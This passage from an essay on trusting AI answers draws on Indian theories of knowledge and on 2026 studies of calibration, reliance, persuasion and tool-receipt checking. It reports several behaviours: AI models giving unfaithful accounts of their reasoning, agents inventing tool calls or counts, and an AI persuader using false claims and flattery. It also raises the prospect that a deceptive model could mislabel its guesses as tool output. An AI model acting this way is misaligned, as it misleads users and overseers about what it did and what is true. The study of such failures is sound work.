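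When a chatbot adds "I am 95% sure", the words may not report any estimate that the model has made of its own reliability. If they don't, a user who infers from them that the answer is true is like someone who mistakes mist for smoke and infers fire, and her reason is unproved. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a stated probability may partly reflect how someone worded the request.

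A stated probability that reflects a real estimate can still be too high. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. Before averaging, a wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.81, while one given with 60% confidence adds only 0.36. Someone who guessed at random among four options and always said "25%" would score 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models did worse. The best two scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, and the model with the most right answers did not have the best score.

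Models also differ in how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was much closer to its stated confidence. A user who switches models therefore can't assume that "95% sure" implies the same accuracy in both.

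A model's confidence estimates may rank answers usefully even when they are too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a more powerful version of GPT-5.6 Sol choose open problems in geometry and estimate its chance of solving each. Its estimates averaged 61.7% over the 87 valid problems, but it solved only nine (10.3%). However, it solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and only five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with those 17, though she would be wrong to expect three quarters of them to be solved. The model was forecasting future work, which may be harder than judging a finished answer.

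### Test scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that developers use to compare models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents one made of tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The benchmark has 136 groups of four closely related questions. The researchers put each question to 18 models six times.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Their calculated rate of answering all four questions in a group correctly, four times each, averaged 85.8%. Some drop was inevitable because this measure requires sixteen right answers in a row instead of one. The first figure is relevant to someone who asks one question once, but a company that runs thousands of similar requests without supervision needs a measure closer to the second.

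Neither figure describes the particular answer a user receives. A benchmark score may be an unproved reason for trusting that answer, because her case may not match the conditions of the test. Kelly and colleagues ran the models at high settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before answering. On the stricter measure, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% at its high setting and 63.1% at its low one, and a user may not know which setting her app uses.

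Accuracy also depends on the type of question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On the stricter measure, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on groups with text alone and 64% to 89% on groups with images. Someone who asks how many jars are in a photograph of a crowded shelf should therefore expect lower accuracy than the headline score. That score also doesn't measure general accuracy, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

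### Asking again

Many users test an answer by asking the question again, which works well for detecting pure guesses. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, although they had told it to answer only if it knew. At least two of the dates had to be wrong, and all three were. When no answer has more support than the others, the reasons for each are counterbalanced.

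Agreement is harder to interpret, because a model can make the same mistake every time. The figures in *Humanity's First Exam* allow a rough estimate of how often asking again would expose a mistake. If someone asked GPT-6.2 Astra each question four times, all four answers would be right for 97.5% of the questions, all four would be wrong for 2.1%, and some would be right and others wrong for 0.4%. For the much weaker GPT-6 Luna, all four would be wrong for 14.6% of the questions and the answers would be mixed for 24.5%. Asking again would therefore expose many of Luna's mistakes but very few of Astra's. Astra is the best model in the study, and its mistakes are the least likely to be caught this way.

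Repeated answers are thus a deviating reason, and the hidden condition is that the answers can fail independently. Asking a different model helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weakness. In one group of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one but rarely failed the other three. Kelly and colleagues also found that in 8% of the wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. If someone changes one detail of a famous riddle, several models may give the solution to the original.

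### Checking the argument itself

These signs are all about the source of an answer, but a user can sometimes ignore the source because the answer comes with an argument she can check. Nyaya philosophers distinguished an inference a person makes for herself from one she sets out for others. When she sets it out for others, she states the sign, the pervasion and an example, so that her hearer can examine each one. If they hold, it does not matter whether the speaker is honest.

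For example, a man asks a chatbot which of two phone contracts is cheaper over two years. It replies that £20 a month plus a £100 fee comes to £580, while £25 a month with no fee comes to £600. He can read the prices in the contracts and do the sums himself, after which he isn't relying on the chatbot for anything.

Many AI systems show steps before the answer, and a user may take these as a record of how the model got there. This is a different and riskier use of the steps. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. In another experiment, a user suggested an answer to a calculation that was too hard for the model, and the model worked backwards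 from the suggestion to produce steps that led to it.

A model can also give a wrong answer after working through the steps correctly. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 cases where models made mistakes while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model derived the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Most of the 132 cases came from small, fast models, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is now old, so these findings do not show how often the strongest current models do the same.

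If the sums are correct, it doesn't matter to the phone customer whether the model did them that way. But someone who can't follow the steps, and trusts the answer because there are steps, has an unproved reason unless the steps actually guided the answer.

### What a checked proof leaves to trust

Mathematical proofs are the strongest example of arguments that anyone can check, at least in principle. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a proof by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which can have infinitely many dimensions but still have lengths and angles, and operators, which are rules for moving every point of a space in a regular way. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space keeps some smaller, closed part of the space within itself. Claude showed that the answer is no by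 constructing a counterexample.

The release included a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. A reader can infer that the theorem is true because the checker accepted it, without relying on a record of past success. If the checker is sound, whatever it accepts follows from the axioms, much as every oak is a tree. The checker's acceptance comes about as close to a classical pervasion as any sign connected with AI.

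The proof also broke a deadlock, since Per Enflo and Charles Neville had each posted a paper in 2023 that claimed the opposite answer. An outsider comparing the papers by their authors' standing would have had counterbalanced reasons, but the formal proof gives her a reason that doesn't depend on standing.

She still takes several things on trust, which Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) helps to distinguish. One is the checking program, which could have a bug. The auditors rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran three separate checkers on it, all of which accepted it. They also confirmed that the proof used only three standard axioms and had no unfinished steps. This test would not detect a flaw in the rules that all three checkers follow, but such a flaw would also threaten much other mathematics.

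Another is that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant. Lean checks a proof of the statement someone typed in, and that statement relies on a shared library's definitions of terms such as "Hilbert space". The auditors traced the definitions and confirmed that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces, not the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians had counterexamples in the 1980s. They also deleted the requirement that the smaller part be closed. The proof then failed, as it should, because the theorem is false without that requirement.

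The study by Khaitan and colleagues shows that a correct proof can fail to answer the intended question. Besides the nine real solutions, the model produced two that relied on gaps in the wording of the problems. In one, the researchers had allowed a quantity to be zero, which left an equation with no real effect. Both answers were correct for the problems as written, but not for the problems as their original authors meant them. Some of the real solutions also assume certain facts of geometry, because Lean's library cannot yet express everything the proofs need. In classical terms, a reader who takes such a proof to settle the original problem without conditions has an unproved reason, because the checker accepted a slightly different claim from the one she has in mind.

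Most people will never run Lean or read the formal statement. They will rely on Anthropic, the auditors or a mathematician such as Cătălin Badea, who has published an explanation of the construction, to tell them that the problem is settled. These speakers can know the matter and want to report it as it is. Ordinary readers therefore again depend on testimony, but from speakers who could check the proof without trusting Claude.

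## Do people's habits of trust track whether the AI is right?

Very few people check a model's record before using its answer, and on the Nyaya view they don't have to. They can believe what they read until they have a reason to doubt it. As practical advice, this works only if doubt tends to arise when an answer is wrong. Jayanta's reassurance to the patient and the student also depends on people usually finding out when they have trusted a bad source. Dignaga and Dharmakirti wanted evidence first, which helps only people who will make the effort to get it.

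Whether each of the three assumptions holds is partly a question of fact, and psychologists and computer scientists have collected a good deal of evidence about it. Applying their results to the classical schools is a modern argument, because they did not design their experiments to test Indian philosophy.

### Why agreement with the AI is not enough

In the standard experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains how to read the results. Switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one is overreliance, and keeping a wrong answer when the AI is right is underreliance. When the person's first answer already matches the AI's, her final answer doesn't show whether she relied on the AI, because she may have trusted only herself.

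The table gives invented results for two people who answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Each person answers 60 correctly at first, and the AI answers 70 correctly.

| What happened (invented figures) | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Already agreed with the AI, and both were right | 40 | 40 |
| Already agreed with the AI, and both were wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Was wrong, switched to the AI's right answer | 25 | 15 |
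| Was wrong, rejected the AI's right answer (underreliance) | 5 | 15 |
| Was right, rejected the AI's wrong answer | 15 | 5 |
| Was right, switched to the AI's wrong answer (overreliance) | 5 | 15 |
| **Final answers that match the AI's** | **80** | **80** |
| **Final answers that are right** | **80** | **60** |

Anna and Ben agreed with the AI equally often, but she gained 20 right answers and he gained none. He would have done better to copy the AI every time. Anna took 25 of her 30 chances to correct a mistake (83%) and kept 15 of the 20 right answers that the AI contradicted (75%). Ben's figures are 50% and 25%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference, so it requires both percentages to be high.

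Some common measures would miss this. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists several, including how often people switch to the AI's answer when they disagree with it, which is 60% for both Anna and Ben. Another is how far people move a numerical estimate towards the AI's. Someone who guesses that a jar holds 100 beans, sees an AI estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, but whether that was wise depends on how many beans the jar holds. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports the switching rate along with people's error rates when the AI is right and when it is wrong, which would show the difference between Anna and Ben.

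### Does doubt arise when an answer is wrong?

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still suspend judgment when an AI answer is available. Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and always let them decline to answer. They picked details that people seldom write about online, and the model they used answered wrongly almost every time.

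In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In another, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, the rate fell from 35% to 1%. When no money was at stake, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Yet in the one experiment that measured confidence, the AI raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

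Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. The researchers found that more capable models often answered most of the questions correctly, so someone used to a better chatbot had some reason to trust this one. By Kumarila's rule, the participants were entitled to believe what they read, although the habit left them wrong nine times out of ten.

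The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse. If the AI had only replaced "I don't know" with mistakes, people would have given as many correct answers as before. Some must therefore have dropped an answer they remembered, or asked the AI before trying to remember. Those who dropped an answer followed the AI despite a conflict between two sources, which the *Nyaya-sutra* lists as a cause of doubt, while those who asked first had not yet recalled an answer that could conflict with the AI's.

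People doubt wrong advice only slightly more than right advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first of three experiments, with 359 people, some worked alone and others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

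People who consulted the chatbot followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same tempting wrong answer anyway, and the researchers did not record people's answers before they consulted it. Scores are a better guide to its influence. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

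A defender of default trust could also cite these figures. If people always behaved this way, access to the chatbot would raise their average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would solve about 69% of the puzzles. Trusting by default is a good habit when the source is good, as Nyaya philosophers thought. But the average doesn't show the cases where the source is bad, and people are poor at noticing those.

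People are better at noticing whether an AI is right when they already know something about the subject. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had an AI adviser discuss questions about physics, probability and similar subjects with students. The first conversation was about a question the student felt sure about. When the AI disagreed with the student, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. On the questions students felt least sure about, it was as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. We would expect this difference from Gangesha's account of semantic fitness.

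People sometimes trust AIs too little as well as too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from two AIs. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, while the AIs misled them in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right. Strong teams tended to trust the AIs too little, and weak teams too much. Underreliance was worst when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, an agreement that makes the mistake hard to see. In those cases, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

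### Explanations, links and contradictions

AI answers usually come with reasons, and many come with links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how these additions affect people's reliance on the answers. In the study, 308 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI that was right half the time, and participants weren't told afterwards which answers were right. The table shows how often people's answers matched the AI's.

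| What the AI gave | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's wrong answers often matched what people already thought. This is why people in the first row seem to prefer false answers. Comparing the rows avoids this problem. An explanation raised agreement whether the AI was right or wrong. Links raised agreement when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so only the links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

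Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million. People agreed with the self-contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time and with the consistent ones 83.3% of the time. The difference may partly reflect the three questions involved. Even so, people usually accepted an answer when the evidence against it was on the same screen. Kumarila expected defeaters to turn up without effort, but a reader can miss one in the explanation itself if she doesn't compare its claims.

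### The model's confidence and the user's

A model's wording can leave out information, present in its internal activity, about whether its answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured this gap in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), using 301 people and three models that are now obsolete. They calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, and asked people who had read the model's explanation how likely the answer was to be right.

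For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right answer only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The obvious remedy is to have the model say how sure it is. Steyvers and colleagues wrote versions of the explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". In the cases where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence, people judged the model's answers more accurately, but their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no better. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know which answer to choose instead.

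A classical philosopher would still count that as progress, because doubt is supposed to make a person stop and look for another source. The experiment gave people no other source, but a patient who reads "I am not sure" about a dose can call a pharmacist.

More recent work has not found a display that solves the problem. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes research in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. If ten answers all carry a score of 80%, the score can't help a user find the two that are wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared a baseline with three displays that marked uncertainty in single word fragments, in relations or in the whole answer. People's confidence in the AI's answers was about the same across all four, between 3.4 and 3.7 out of 5. It was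 higher when the AI was right, so people had some sense of which answers were right, but marking uncertainty in finer detail did not improve it.

A confidence display is also useful only if the model's estimates are accurate, and often they are not. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, adds that users must believe the stated confidence indicates accuracy. Someone who has learned to ignore the standard warning under every chatbot window may also ignore a meaningful one.

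### Does experience correct misplaced trust?

Jayanta's student learns within a few days whether the book was worth opening. Jones and colleagues tested what happens when people do and don't find out whether an AI's advice was right. In their third experiment, 420 students had five exchanges with an AI adviser, some as full conversations and others as one-line hints. For some students the adviser was right in the first four exchanges, and for others it was wrong in all four. Half the students learned the correct answer after each exchange. In the fifth exchange, the AI always argued for a wrong answer to a question the student had already answered correctly with about 95% confidence.

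Among students who had conversations and learned the correct answers, the AI won the last argument 21% of the time after four mistakes in a row and 67% of the time after being right four times. Among those who didn't learn the correct answers, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference small enough to be chance, so the mistakes had no detectable effect on them.

The result supports Jayanta where feedback exists. Four corrections were enough to change people's behaviour substantially, and nobody had to investigate the adviser beforehand. But his argument does not apply to cases without feedback, which Jones and colleagues think are common. The results of dietary or financial advice may take years to appear, a failed job application has many possible causes, and some historical and political questions never get a definite answer. The patient in Jayanta's own example may also lack clear feedback.

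People also trusted the AI from the start and lost that trust only when they learned of its mistakes. Jones and colleagues had expected them to start out wary and become more trusting. In the second experiment, where none of the 128 students received feedback, the AI won the last argument about 90% of the time, whatever its record. As descriptions of how people behave, Reid's and Kumarila's views fit these results better than Hume's or the Buddhists'.

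Feedback made one group of students do worse. Those who knew that the AI had been right four times gave up a correct answer more often than those who knew nothing about its record. This result illustrates Dharmakirti's warning about relying on a speaker's record. Still, the students' trust was reasonable, because the researchers had arranged for a reliable adviser to turn unreliable without warning, and outside a laboratory an adviser with a good record is usually worth following.

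Experience can also mislead when an AI's errors follow a pattern. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with help from an AI. When its training data contained too many cases of dengue, people found it harder to judge when to rely on it. With balanced data, their judgment improved as they went on.

Shaw and Nave combined feedback with money in their third experiment, with 450 participants. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Still, they followed more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of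 the feedback from that of the money.

Marcoccia and colleagues gave participants ten cents for each right answer and took away ten for each wrong one. They reminded participants of this at every question but gave no feedback. Among people who could consult the AI, the incentive raised the share of right answers from 11% to 16% and the share of questions they declined to answer from 2% to 8%. People with the same incentive but no AI declined 41% of the time. Small rewards make people more careful, but don't come close to restoring the doubt that people have without the AI.

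### The effort of getting evidence

In Kim and colleagues' study, participants could easily meet the Buddhist demand for evidence by clicking links to real, mostly accurate pages. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may explain only part of the difference.

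Those who clicked spent about two minutes on a question instead of one. The extra minute matters little for one answer but adds up if people check every answer in a working day. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and the rate of checking sources was 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The settings differed in several ways, but people may well check more when they have to account for what they are doing.

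Designers have tried to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. A cognitive forcing function interrupts automatic acceptance, for example by making a person commit to an answer before she sees the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), these functions reduce overreliance in one-off decisions more dependably than explanations do. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem.

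Answering a question before seeing the AI's answer resembles Dharmakirti's rule of turning to scripture only as a last resort. It also creates the conflict that doubt requires in Nyaya theory, because a person who has written down "15 milligrams" will notice when the AI gives 150.

The evidence for these steps is mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the AI's influence, especially on people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Shaw and Nave likewise found that people who enjoy effortful thinking did better when the chatbot was wrong. The people who most need these steps may therefore benefit least from them. People also tend to find the most effective versions frustrating, and they can switch to a product without them.

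*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* reports that some interventions reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. If Ben became suspicious of everything the AI said, he would keep more of his own answers, whether they were right or wrong.

These experiments don't refute Dharmakirti, because he was saying what knowledge requires, and people's failure to meet a standard doesn't show that it is wrong. But a rule that most people won't follow gives them little protection, and those who run AI systems can't rely on users to check the outputs.

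### A source that argues back

Vatsyayana's traveller hears a short statement and decides whether to act on it. A chatbot can answer each objection as it comes up, faster than any person could.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text for a median of 14 minutes. The AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them.

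The quantity of text the AI produced seems to explain much of its advantage. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Without the limit, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. In a 14-minute conversation, that leaves the other person roughly 23 seconds per claim, including time spent typing.

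The listeners could hardly tell when claims were false. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. This is strong evidence against relying on doubt to arise by itself in a fast conversation. These listeners had no particular reason to suspect any single claim and no time to look for one.

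Political opinions do not have right answers in the way that puzzles do, so a change of opinion is not in itself overreliance. The AI's effect had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. But a temporary effect can still have lasting results if people act before it fades. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

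Jones and colleagues test more directly whether argument can overcome doubt, because their questions had right answers. Some students received only one-line hints from the AI, while others talked to it. Among students who had just learned that the AI was wrong four times in a row, 6% of those who saw only the hints followed the fifth, compared with 21% of those who talked to it. The conversation persuaded some students to set aside a defeater they already had. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, which supports Vachaspati's view that a speaker's motives belong in a theory of testimony.

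*AI Watchdog* found no study of whether forcing steps protect people from manipulation in longer conversations. Writing down an answer before the conversation starts would at least let a person compare it with what she believes at the end.

### Can an experiment show that someone knows?

Suppose Anna wrongly thought that most South Americans live in Brazil, then read the AI's correct answer and changed her mind. Researchers would record this as a success, but their record wouldn't show whether the answer came from a trustworthy speaker, which Uddyotakara would want to know. Dharmakirti would still object that her only evidence was someone's words.

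Measures of confidence don't show whether people have confirmed what they believe, since on Jayanta's account people can feel no doubt about things they have not confirmed. A refusal to answer is probably the closest thing in these experiments to Nyaya doubt, but people can also refuse because they are bored.

A person's response to a single question does not show why they were right. Someone who rejects a false answer because she spotted the mistake gets the same score as someone who rejects everything a machine tells her. The difference appears over many questions, because the second person also rejects the true answers.

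No similar evidence would settle the disagreement between Uddyotakara and Dharmakirti. Further questions might show that Anna had a good source, but the two philosophers could agree on that and still disagree about whether she knew the answer when she switched.

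## What happened when Indian categories of knowledge were built into AI systems?

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most people never opened the links showing where an AI's answer came from. A few engineers and scholars have tried to automate part of this checking by sorting an AI system's claims according to the Indian list of sources of knowledge. Their projects all date from 2025 or 2026, and most use the list but omit the conditions that classical philosophers attached to each source.

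### How NabaOS checks an agent's claims

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as an email search or a web browser. The user usually sees only the model's report of what the tools returned. The model may report five emails when the search found three, or describe a search that never took place. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents a way to catch such mistakes. The method is part of NabaOS, open software for running agents on a user's own machine.

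Suppose a user asks whether Alice has written to her about a deadline. The system works as follows:

1. The model requests an email search. The software that runs the agent carries it out, because the model can't do so itself.
2. The software writes a receipt that records the tool, the time, the number of results and key facts such as the senders' names. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge one.
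3. The model receives the search results and the receipt's number, and writes its answer. It labels each claim with a kind of source and cites the receipt that supports it.
4. A checking program compares the claims with the receipts.
5. The user sees the answer with one of five trust levels, such as "fully verified" or "unreliable".

| Label | Example of a claim | What the checker looks for |
|---|---|---|
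| Perception | Alice sent you three emails | A receipt with the same number and facts |
| Inference | Alice seems worried about the deadline | Emails from Alice in the receipt |
| Comparison | This project resembles last year's | Whether the comparison is valid, though the step-by-step account gives no procedure for this |
| Testimony | Reuters expects interest rates to rise | A record that the agent fetched a Reuters page |
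| Absence | No emails match your search | A receipt with no results |
| Ungrounded | A claim with no evidence from any tool | Nothing; the checker flags the claim |

The labels are more informative than just "verified" or "unverified". Alice's worry is not in the search results, but it may be a sensible reading of them, and the user can see from the label "inference" that she should judge it for herself.

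### What the NabaOS test measured

Basu tested the system on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 had no errors and 1,200 had planted errors, with 200 scenarios for each of six kinds of error.

| Planted error | Share that NabaOS caught |
|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94.2% |
| False claim that a search found nothing | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
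| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% |
| Source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of the error-free scenarios. The best rival method, a program that predicts errors from features of the answer, caught 68% and gave false alarms on 10%. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers caught 45%.

The overall figure doesn't match the table. Each kind of error appeared equally often, so the overall rate should be the average of the six rates, which is 87%. The paper's rates for the four languages average 91%, although they cover the same 1,200 scenarios. The difference is about 43 scenarios, too few to change which method did best.

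A more serious limit is that the planted errors closely match what the checker looks for. For example, Basu created a wrong count by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails" in a correct answer, and the checker compares counts. Models also make subtler mistakes. A summary could turn Alice's polite question into a complaint while getting every name and number right, and Basu acknowledges that receipts may not reveal this kind of distortion.

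Errors were also very common in the test, which affects how likely a warning is to be correct. If one answer in ten contained an error in ordinary use, and the rates of 91% and 4% still held, the system would correctly flag 91 out of 1,000 answers, wrongly flag 36 and miss nine errors. More than a quarter of its warnings would be false, compared with about 2% in the test.

Some of the checks also depend on labels that the model itself supplies. The checker can find an invented receipt or a wrong count without labels, but it relies heavily on them to separate inferences from observations. Models followed the labelling instructions 85% to 92% of the time, and the system treats an unlabelled answer as ungrounded. A model that had learned to deceive could label its guesses as tool output.

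### Teaching small models a Nyaya procedure

Sathish (2026), in *Pramana*, tried to change how a model reasons instead of checking what it reports. The method was fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a small set of examples. The examples were worked solutions to logic puzzles, such as working out which of three people owns which pet. Each solution goes through six phases:

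1. State what is in doubt.
2. List the sources of knowledge.
3. Argue for each step in the five-part Nyaya form, which includes a general rule and an example.
4. Assume the opposite and look for a contradiction.
5. Check for the five kinds of pseudo-reason.
6. Conclude either that the answer is known or that it is a hypothesis in need of verification.

Sathish used 20 examples to train a version of Meta's Llama with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 55 to train an eight-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1, setting aside about a fifth of each set to monitor the training. On ten test puzzles, the smaller model solved five and the larger one solved all ten, which is the paper's main result. Both models followed the full format on only four puzzles. They most often left out the section that checks for pseudo-reasons.

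Other figures in the same paper conflict with the perfect score. In a direct comparison with the original models, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's score from 0% to 20% but left the larger one's at 40%. A length limit cut answers short in that comparison, which may explain the low scores. A separate breakdown by puzzle type adds up to four right answers out of ten, which matches neither model's main score. At least two of the ten test puzzles also have the same labels as puzzles among the original 20 examples, so they may not have been new to the models. These results give little reason to think the training made the larger model more accurate.

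Even a clear improvement would not show that Nyaya was responsible for it, because Sathish did not train a model on the same puzzles in another structured format. One experiment compared prompts with and without the Nyaya template, but it used models that had already learned the format, with ten puzzles for each condition. A fair test would train three copies of a model on the same puzzles, one with solutions in the Nyaya phases, one with solutions under neutral headings such as "facts", "rule" and "check", and one with ordinary step-by-step solutions. Testing all three on several hundred new puzzles would then show whether the Nyaya phases helped. They would have to help a good deal to justify the length of the answers, which ran to about 3,200 tokens (word fragments), roughly ten times as many as ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

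### An audit of a Gita chatbot

In *Uncovering Algorithmic Avidyā in Generative AI* (*avidyā* means ignorance), Dana and Adnyana (2026) audited Gita-GPT, a chatbot that answers questions by drawing on the *Bhagavad Gita*, a Hindu scripture. They used perception, inference, comparison and testimony as headings for the audit. They gave the chatbot 15 prompts meant to expose weaknesses and compared its answers with texts that Balinese Hindus treat as authoritative. They graded each answer as a pass, a fail or mixed, and sorted the failures under the four headings.

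The chatbot failed most clearly when asked for the first verse of Chapter 19 of the *Gita*. The book has only 18 chapters, but the chatbot presented a real verse from Chapter 2 as the opening of Chapter 19, a mistake anyone with a copy of the book can confirm.

Most of the other verdicts depend on accepting the Balinese standard. The chatbot said that a surgeon with blood on his clothes could enter a temple if his heart was pure, and this answer failed because Balinese rules bar anyone who is ritually impure. A Balinese worshipper would have good reason to complain, but a Hindu elsewhere might not. Dharmakirti's tests of scripture had the same weakness of depending on a standard that not everyone accepts.

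The results tables list 12 failures and three passes. One case, about whether online shaming can be a form of karma, appears under both comparison and inference, so there are 14 different cases. The discussion section describes two of the three passes as serious failures. The method section doesn't mention a second grader, repeated prompts or another chatbot for comparison. The audit therefore shows that Gita-GPT made particular mistakes, but it can't support the paper's conclusion that generative AI is "fundamentally incapable of mediating sacred knowledge".

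### Other projects, and the missing user study

Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a standard record that AI agents would attach to their claims in regulated fields such as lending and insurance. The record labels each claim as a measurement, inference, analogy or citation, four types that Kadaboina derives from the Indian list. An insurer's agent might record an applicant's credit score as a measurement, the price it calculated as an inference and the company's pricing policy as a citation. An auditor could later rerun the check on each claim.

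According to the proposal, such a check can show that the agent applied the pricing rule as written, but not that the rule is fair. The word "verified" can still mislead. If an agent claims that two cases are similar without giving a score, the claim counts as verified if the program can compute any score, however low. Kadaboina checked the protocol's logic extensively, but the paper's pilot study examined a rival method, in which language models review one another's work.

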